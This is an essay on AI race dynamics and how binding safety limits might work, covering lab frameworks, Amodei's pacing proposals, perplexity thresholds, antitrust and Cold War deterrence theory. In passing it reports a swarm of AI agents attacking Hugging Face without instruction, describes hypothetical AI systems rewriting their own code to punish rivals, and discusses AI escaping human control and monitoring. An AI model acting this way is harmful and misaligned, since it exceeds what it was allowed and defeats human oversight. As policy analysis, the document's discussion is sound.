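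OpenAI's clause dates from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles the most severe risks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI says that before adjusting its requirements, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out this clause.

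The wording has some strengths. The clause is triggered by a rival's release, which outsiders can verify, unlike a guess about what a competitor was about to build. The public announcement also makes it harder for OpenAI to loosen its rules quietly.

The remaining conditions are weaker, because OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, the minimum standard also falls whenever the least careful developer lowers its standards. Checking the overall risk should prevent that, but once a dangerous model is on the market, almost any one company's addition to the danger looks small. Several companies could each reach that conclusion in good faith and together increase the danger considerably. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old clause similarly gave the company a reason to argue that its contribution was minor.

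### Would slowing down forfeit the lead?

People who oppose any binding commitment say an escape clause comes too late, because by the time a developer confirms that a rival is ahead and unsafe, it may be too far behind to catch up. They think a limit that only one side observes just lets the other side build the dangerous model, and leaves the cautious side with less say over what happens next. The AI researcher known as davidad, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks voluntary slowdowns were worth trying in 2024, when they might have led towards an international agreement. He considers that implausible in 2026, and now believes racing gives most people alive today their best chance of a good outcome.

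The argument often relies on the assumption that if the United States slows down, Chinese developers will carry on at the same speed until they take the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tested this assumption and found it too simple, because much of China's speed comes from following the United States.

The ChinaTalk analysis starts with the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, judged by public release dates. It adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while before releasing them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months if China could not learn from American models.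 IFP thinks that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone who blocks the wind. Besides using distillation, they can buy training materials months later at a fraction of the price and copy techniques that American companies have already shown to work. If the American companies slow down, Chinese developers lose some of this advantage.

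IFP's figures also suggest that a cut in computing power might shorten the American lead by less than people expect. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead if all four add the same amount. American companies that gave up half their computing power would still have eight times as much as their rivals, and a lead of just under ten months before distillation. If Chinese developers then closed half of that lead through distillation, as they seem to now, it would shrink from about six and a half months to about five.

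ChinaTalk argues that limits on what developers may use, such as computing power or AI that automates research, would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Requiring companies to hold new models back for longer safety tests would probably preserve the real gap, because an extra six-month delay would also make Chinese developers wait six more months to learn from those models. But a release delay doesn't slow development inside the company, so it would do little about dangers that arise before release.

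These are rough estimates, and the evidence on distillation is thin. They also depend on American companies continuing to leak. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways round them. If such defences hold, China will find it harder to keep up, but it will also slow down less when the United States does. Even when a company hides its model's reasoning, Chinese developers can learn from the code the model writes and the actions it takes. ChinaTalk suspects they have gained most in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

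Even if the estimates are right, they are about countries. They weaken the claim that the United States can't regulate its own developers without first reaching an agreement with China. But a single American company can take little reassurance from them, because its closest rivals may be other American companies with plenty of chips and no need to copy its models.

### Limits in the wrong place

The other argument against binding would apply even to a developer with no rival. Committing early binds the developer to a guess about where its limit should be, when waiting would let it use what it learns in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

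Suppose a developer considers binding itself to pause when its model reaches a certain test score, and there is an even chance that the score is a good sign of danger. If it is, pausing brings a net benefit of 6. If it isn't, pausing achieves nothing and brings a net loss of 4. A developer that has bound itself pauses in both cases, for an expected net benefit of 1, while one that has kept its discretion and uses it well pauses only when the score is a good sign of danger, for an expected net benefit of 3.

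The second developer does better only if it would pause when it should. If commercial pressure led it to carry on in two-thirds of those cases, its average would fall to 1, the same as if it had bound itself. If it carried on more often than that, binding itself would be better. Both sides could accept this calculation and still disagree, because they have different views of how a company behaves when a pause is expensive. Karnofsky's account of pressure on the old risk assessments supports his case against rigid thresholds, but it is also some reason to doubt that the same company would use its discretion well.

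There is good evidence that limits set early can be poorly chosen. One of Anthropic's original triggers for ASL-3 was a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided. In October 2024, the company demoted this trigger to a checkpoint for further testing because it had decided that the abilities it had specified did not call for such strong safeguards. It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a limit. In biology, Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time studies like this finish, the company has more powerful models.

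A developer can keep some of the option value by allowing itself to move a limit while its models are still far below it and forbidding changes once they come close. Karnofsky suggests something similar when he argues that Anthropic was right to revise its policy early, because other developers would have taken a last-minute change as a sign that they could scrap their own commitments as soon as those commitments became inconvenient. But a developer would still have to decide in advance what counts as close, which is difficult if the tests are as ambiguous as the biology ones.

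### Commitment races

Hurrying to commit before a rival does creates its own danger. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such agents give in to believable threats because giving in is the better choice once the threat is in place. Each agent also knows that the others will give in, so whoever commits first can demand a great deal. Each therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before it has learned much about the others or thought the matter through.

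An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other agent committed earlier. Two agents that each commit without knowing of the other's commitment may lock themselves into a collision, as in the game of chicken.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems take the seemingly sensible precaution of altering their own code so that they will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. But they use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one system seems like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

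One objection is that clever agents would foresee this problem and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that they might all gain from thinking for longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may act before they are wise enough to avoid the mistake. Another objection is that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people. He answered that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do it by changing a few lines of code. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, and his argument concerned idealised agents, without evidence from real negotiations.

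The risk that developers will rush to commit is a stronger argument against threats than against safety limits. If two developers rush to promise that they will stop at a dangerous capability, at worst both will stop too soon. But if each promises to race or retaliate unless the other gives way, neither can back down.

Conditional commitments can fail when developers define a breach differently. Suppose two developers each promise to hold back for as long as the other does. One might count any large training run as a breach, while the other counts only the release of a new model. If the second developer starts a run that it considers harmless, the first resumes work as it promised to. The second takes that as a breach and resumes too, so the pause ends even though both have kept their word. Agreeing on a definition before committing could prevent this, but a developer in a hurry to commit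 may not allow time for it.

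## The case for limits that bind all rivals together

If one rule covered all developers, each would no longer need its own definition of a breach. Supporters of shared limits think this would also remove the best excuse for racing, because many developers say they would slow down if their rivals did. Supporters want a limit that applies to every developer, can be checked by outsiders and is preferably enforced by law.

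With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a law that fined any racing developer 3 would make holding back the better choice whatever its rival did. If the rival held back, a developer would earn 3 by holding back too, and the fine would reduce its payoff from racing from 5 to 2. If the rival raced, the developer would get 0 by holding back and −2 by racing. Both developers would therefore hold back and earn 3 each, without paying the fine. A fine that one company imposed only on itself would not change its rival's choice.

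### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The signatories argue that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not call for a slowdown now.

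Signing required little of these people, so the list is weak evidence of what their employers would do under pressure. It could still help if the race is an assurance game, where expectations matter most. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks pacing will work only if it is international, and warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

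### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, Amodei (2026) set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Two developments then persuaded him that it had become necessary. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

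By pacing, he means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment (making models reliably pursue the goals people intend).

Amodei's first step is to put independent evaluators inside each company. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he offered them desks, badges, company computers and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish what they found, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would need government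 help. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes this third step as a ladder of four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and OpenAI soon matched it. Infobae points out that this step lets outsiders watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. Amodei started there because he thinks no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it. But the checks have so far been weaker than he promised. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in with less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

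### Five principles for a law

On 30 November 2026, Amodei called for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his view that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, but only for frontier companies.

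Amodei's first principle is that a company should assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Under the second, government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. The fourth would limit the speed of AI self-improvement. Under the fifth, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and would block any model that passed a threshold without them. Amodei suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body at the US standards agency NIST, for this role. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but gives no figures for the thresholds.

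The fifth principle resembles Anthropic's original if-then commitments, except that the company would no longer judge its own compliance. It also goes further than the bill Anthropic has been lobbying for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, citing Politico, reports that the bill would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report the danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to persuade a federal judge. Under the proposal in Amodei's essay, an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent.

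### How the speed limit would work

Under the speed limit, a company that built a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

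Suppose a model takes 120 days to build its successor, and each new model works twice as fast as the one before. The first four successors would take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, for a total of 225. With a 60-day wait before each new model could start work, they would take up to 465 days. The wait would lengthen the first interval by half and make the last one five times as long, so it would slow development most when self-improvement was fastest. The real delay would be shorter, because developers could keep working with the older model during each wait. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. In this example, a 14-day wait would bring the total to at most 281 days.

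To enforce the rule, an agency would have to define "significantly more capable" so that a company couldn't improve its models in many small steps, none of which triggered the wait. It would also have to decide when the waiting period starts, since a half-trained model may already be useful for research. And it would need records of which model did which work. A model that writes training code or produces training data is clearly helping to build its successor, but one that fixes a bug in software shared by the safety and capabilities teams is harder to classify. An embedded evaluator could inspect the records, but someone outside the company would see very little.

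The agency might also want to know how much AI is speeding up research overall. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would base the limit on this kind of measurement. Governments would specify how much automated research is likely to be dangerous. Past that point, they would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to start preparing now, but they are not certain that pacing research this way would do more good than harm.

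### OpenAI's alternative

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, offered a different proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that even an AI with perfectly aligned goals might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

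Altman and Brockman also complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. They say its pause in September hurt its competitive position.

They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, used alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is

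L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity is e to the power L, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A lower score means better predictions.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a log-perplexity score they will not go below until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One candidate is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Log-perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and on OpenAI's main test set it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, that is like choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking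 mathematics, and he expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki concedes that developers use different training and test data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that perplexity does not measure any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small improvements may bring larger jumps in ability. He also accepts that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, the first stage of training. This could be the most serious weakness. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all the progress in between, including the arrival of models trained to reason step by step.

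A developer close to the limit would also have a reason to score badly, for example by training on less text like the test set. OpenAI's test set is its own internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Still, publishing the figures is a stronger signal than the essay because it meant giving competitors useful information. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common scale.

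### How tightly each proposal would bind

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers the limit | Who checks | What a breach costs | How fast the rule could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | No limit yet | Nobody yet | Nothing | Does not apply |
| Amodei's first step | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | Nothing, since access is continuous | Embedded evaluators | A critical public report | Quickly, because it is voluntary |
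| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | A risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Registered outside evaluators | A court order against release | As fast as Congress could amend it |
| Amodei's five principles | US frontier companies | A much more capable model, or one that lacks the required safeguards | Government agencies and licensed evaluators | A block on training, internal use or release | An agency could change the waiting period and thresholds, but Congress would have to change the rest |
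| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Developers that agree to it | Perplexity and other tests | Not specified | Not specified | As fast as the developers could agree |

Altman and Brockman want their limits to rise as confidence in safety grows, but they do not say who would judge whether it has grown. If the developers decided, they would do so under the same commercial pressure that weakened Anthropic's policy.

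Amodei would let an agency decide, and it could react quickly if the danger grew. But it could just as quickly shorten the waiting period or set thresholds so high that no model reached them. A government that fears losing a race may find its earlier limits as inconvenient as a company would. Amodei's plan offers some protection against this, because federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every rule.

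### Who would gain, and would it be legal?

Many critics distrust the plan because of who wrote it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because he thinks bank supervisors are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. The November principles partly address this objection by letting the government block a model. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the plan, still asks how the audits would be enforced. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy for its real decisions.

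The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns that heavy regulation would crush new companies while established ones could afford to comply. It also questions the independence of METR, which it says gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Amodei's November plan allows for evaluators who work directly for the government, which would address the concern about independence if the government could find enough qualified people.

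In August, Amodei replied to the charge of protecting incumbents by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. But *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column on the conservative site Hot Air, quotes a critic who says that Anthropic's sample legislation counts any model trained with 10²⁵ computing operations as "frontier". The thresholds in the California and New York laws are ten times higher, and today's leading models use about 100 times as many operations. If the critic is right, the definition could cover companies well behind the leaders unless the bill also exempts them by size. Congress could solve the problem by raising the threshold.

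Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a voluntary agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts sometimes condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, warns that a joint pause might be treated this way. A credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and those details could make it look like a pact about when competitors will bring products to market.

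Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of prosecution may also discourage joint testing and information sharing, and explores how antitrust policy could allow both. Amodei's September plan relied on an antitrust waiver from the US government. A law that imposed the limit directly would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal with each other. Altman and Brockman's proposal is more exposed to antitrust challenges because it depends on an agreement between developers.

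### Washington and Beijing

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) endorsed Amodei's September plan within two days. President Trump did not endorse it. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express. The White House later agreed to a Super Intelligence accord with leading companies, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it does not provide the legal limit he wants.

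Some members of Congress think Amodei asks for too little. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who called in September for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by promoting a bill he proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would leave an agency less room to relax the limit later, but supporters would have to get it past a president who opposes much milder measures.

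Beijing was hostile too. Hot Air reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". China has some grounds for suspicion, because the plan invites it to cooperate on safety but also asks Washington to tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Amodei argues that the United States can slow down safely only if it protects its lead. The New Indian Express doubts that this will bring China to an agreement, and argues that greater fear of catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, makes a country that is behind stop racing. China may already have some of that fear, since it warns in its AI safety framework that AI is starting to accelerate its own development.

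Hot Air considers pacing impossible because China will not take part. It cites a Chinese model released in November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. The narrow gap is a reason to doubt that the American lead is large, but it doesn't address ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese developers would slow down too.

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted a limit, they would struggle to check that it was being followed. Amodei compares his international speed limit to the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies may find ways around limits on inputs such as computing power. Embedded evaluators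 could see much more, but neither country is likely to admit the other's.

Fist and colleagues therefore recommend faster work on technology that would let countries verify an agreement without trusting each other, which is close to what the employees requested in July. Washington and Beijing have started with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less trust.

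## The case for enforcing limits by threat

Some strategists think a limit between the United States and China will hold only if each fears what the other would do after a breach. No court can force either country to comply, and a hotline lets them talk about a breach but gives neither a way to make the other stop. The idea comes from the Cold War, and so does its main difficulty, which is getting an opponent to believe a threat that would also hurt the country making it.

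In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. To make a promise to defend an ally believable, a country may have to put itself in a position where it can't avoid responding to an attack.

### The Berlin garrison

During the Cold War, the Western allies kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany. About 7,000 of them were American. They could not have stopped the Soviet army. Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that after such losses the United States could not have backed down without wrecking its reputation. The Soviet leaders could see this, so it was up to them whether to start a much larger war. Strategists call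 a small force with this role a tripwire. (AI companies use the same word for a capability threshold, but crossing one of those triggers the company's own safeguards.)

Schelling thought the commitment was believable partly because it was precise. Western troops occupied a clearly bounded area. The allies' commitment to Berlin as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up in 1961, they could interpret it as not requiring them to use force. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had expected the allies to interpret it that way.

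### Leaving something to chance

Even in West Berlin, the United States never specified exactly what it would do. Schelling wrote that it was threatening to start "a process that may quickly get out of hand". In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he had earlier called this kind of threat "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still take a step, such as sending troops towards a fight, after which neither side fully controls events. For the threat to work, the opponent only has to believe that such a step might lead to disaster, even if the leader would never choose that outcome.

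Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war. An attacker would gain 5 by seizing a piece of territory if no war followed, and a defender that did nothing would lose 10 in reputation. If the defender threatens certain war, the attacker won't believe it, because the defender would rather lose 10 than 100. But suppose the defender can respond in a way that carries a 7 per cent risk of war. Each side's expected loss from war is then 7. The defender would rather respond than lose 10 by doing nothing, and the attacker stays out because a 93 per cent chance of gaining 5 doesn't make up for that expected loss. With these numbers, any risk between about 5 and 10 per cent makes the threat both credible and enough to deter the attacker.

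If the attacker stands to gain 20 instead, it will stay out only if the risk of war is above about 17 per cent, and the defender won't run a risk that high. A threat then works only if the defender also has more to lose by doing nothing. This matters for AI because both the winner's gain and the loser's loss could be very large.

### Do tripwires deter attacks?

Reiter and Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that strategists have relied too much on small tripwire forces, because a government can accept the deaths of its soldiers and stay out of a wider war. The United States withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, and neither withdrawal caused a public backlash. In the autumn of 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

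Even an attacker that expects the deaths to provoke a response may go ahead if it can win quickly. In what strategists call a *fait accompli*, the attacker takes the territory before reinforcements arrive, then uses its new position to make a counterattack too damaging to attempt. Reiter and Poast think a force deters this only if it is large enough to stop the attack or slow it down.

The best evidence offered for enforcing limits by threat comes from Korea. In March 1949, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, compared with a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, most of the Americans had left, and North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting on a fast victory so that the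 Americans would "not have time to come to their senses".

Stalin had good reason to worry about an American response, since the United States did intervene, but the small force had not stopped him. His insistence on speed suggests that he was counting on a *fait accompli*. Some historians instead blame a speech by the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, that seemed to leave South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, but Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed it as a "smokescreen". Stalin also had other reasons to act, including a wish to keep China from challenging his leadership of the communist world, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the war.

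They also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany in 1914, because the German war plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly. This claim is more speculative, since Britain had no troops there and Belgian neutrality made it politically difficult to send any.

Soviet and East German archives have weakened the case that the Berlin garrison deterred an attack. They show leaders discussing East Germany's economy, the flow of refugees and whether to close the border, but not an invasion of West Berlin, even as a contingency. Reiter and Poast conclude that there was no planned attack to deter. They may be right, but leaders may also have not discussed an invasion because they assumed it would mean war, so Berlin is poor evidence for either side.

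### What the public would support

Musgrave and Ward tested part of the theory directly in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a preprint that led to the journal article *The tripwire effect* (2023). They asked Americans about imaginary attacks on troops stationed abroad, using two kinds of experiment. A vignette experiment gives people different versions of the same short story to see whether changing a detail changes their answers. A conjoint experiment varies several features of a scenario at once to separate their effects.

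In Musgrave and Ward's surveys, imaginary attacks increased support for escalation only modestly, and Reiter and Poast report that the increase appeared only in some scenarios. The answers fitted a desire for revenge better than a concern for reputation, on which Schelling's account of Berlin relied heavily.

Other surveys found a clearer reaction to deaths when a president had failed to carry out a threat. Michael Tomz told some participants that a president had threatened to push back an invader and then done nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they also learned that 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. This suggests that deaths add to the political penalty for breaking an explicit promise, even if deaths alone create little demand for war.

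*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago doctoral dissertation, argues that small tripwire forces constrain a government through nationalism, and that other scholars have underestimated these forces' political power. An imaginary attack may not reproduce the nationalism that follows a real one. But Reiter and Poast cite Rachel Stein's research, which found that a public's desire for revenge is a latent source of support for war that leaders can activate with rhetoric. A tripwire may therefore help a leader who wants to fight more than it constrains one who doesn't.

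This is a reason not to rely on public outrage to enforce limits on AI. Voters who react only modestly to soldiers' deaths are unlikely to demand a confrontation over a training run. A threat is more likely to work if the country making it would want to carry it out anyway and can stop the project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

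A rival would have reason to stop a state's AI project even without knowing whether the state would keep control of its AI. If the project succeeded and the state kept control, it might be able to dominate everyone else. If the state lost control, the AI could endanger every country, including those that had stayed out of the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that rises from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres. They want governments to make the ladder clear in advance, so that a rival doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities, which would reduce deaths if one were attacked.

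The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Because each could retaliate with missiles hidden in submarines, neither had to strike first. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, which might let the rival block any retaliation. MAIM therefore depends much more on detecting a breach in time.

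MAIM also differs from Schelling's example of the Berlin garrison, a tripwire meant to make the United States carry out a threat it might prefer to abandon. Under MAIM, a state that expected its rival to dominate it would have its own reasons to carry out the sabotage. In Schelling's terms, declaring that it would do so is closer to a warning than a threat, and so easier to believe. But that applies mainly to the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. At the top, a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war worse than losing the race, so declaring an intention to launch one is a threat in the full sense and relies on leaving something to chance.

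### Where to put the red line

A state that wants to avoid sabotage has to know what would provoke it. "An aggressive bid for dominance" is closer to the vague commitment to Berlin as a whole than to the marked border of the western sector. Whether a project counts as such a bid depends partly on the intentions behind it, and a company building a better commercial model may use the same chips and methods as a government seeking dominance. A rival deciding whether to carry out a dangerous attack could easily persuade itself that the line had not been crossed.

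MIRI, a research institute that advocates halting work on smarter-than-human AI, compares the idea in *Refining MAIM* with an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its co-founders. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement violated it. Such a scheme assumes that outsiders can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress, and that doing so would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

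It is hard to choose a line that meets all these conditions. A limit on the size of data centres would be fairly easy to observe and would leave plenty of time to respond, but it would also restrict much ordinary commercial work. A ban on AI that carries out AI research without human help would target the danger more directly. But outsiders would find a breach harder to detect, and by the time they did, the project might be nearly complete.

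In Yudkowsky's version, states would first agree on an international rule and then use force against those who break it. If each state instead chose its own red line and acted on its own suspicions, two states could each believe the other had crossed a line first. An agreed line would reduce this risk, but negotiating one would face the same political problems that make an international pacing law difficult.

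### Seeing a breach

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress reliably than MAIM's creators acknowledge. Satellites can't show what the computers inside a data centre are doing, and ChinaTalk estimates that a state relying on American companies' public releases would start about two months behind.

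Watching more closely also produces false alarms. Suppose a country runs 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance, and a rival's spies flag a real bid nine times out of ten and a harmless project one time in ten. On average, they will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so about two in three alarms will be false. If the rival sabotages every project its spies flag, it will mostly attack harmless ones. If it demands stronger evidence, it will miss more real bids or find them later.

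False alarms weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent projects. A state has a reason to stay below the line only if doing so protects it from attack. If it expects sabotage even when it shows restraint, it might as well race and hide its work as best it can. Schelling made a similar point with a story from the Greek commander Xenophon, who put his own men in front of an impassable ravine to show that they would not run, but left his enemies a way to escape when he attacked them.

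### Would sabotage stop anything?

*Against racing to AGI* presents deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but argues that it is implausible that threats could stop AI progress permanently. At most, it argues, they would slow development and perhaps hold back the most advanced systems for a while. That may be enough for supporters of pacing. Both sides would face the threat, so both would slow down, whereas in a race each side's speed puts more pressure on the other.

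A delay will matter less to a patient rival. Reiter and Poast point out that American troops in South Vietnam failed to deter North Vietnam partly because it was willing to fight a long war. A government that would accept superintelligence in five years instead of three might tolerate occasional sabotage. Engineers may also mistake covert sabotage for a technical fault, in which case it would slow the project without showing the government that it had crossed a line. An open attack would make that clearer but carry a greater risk of retaliation.

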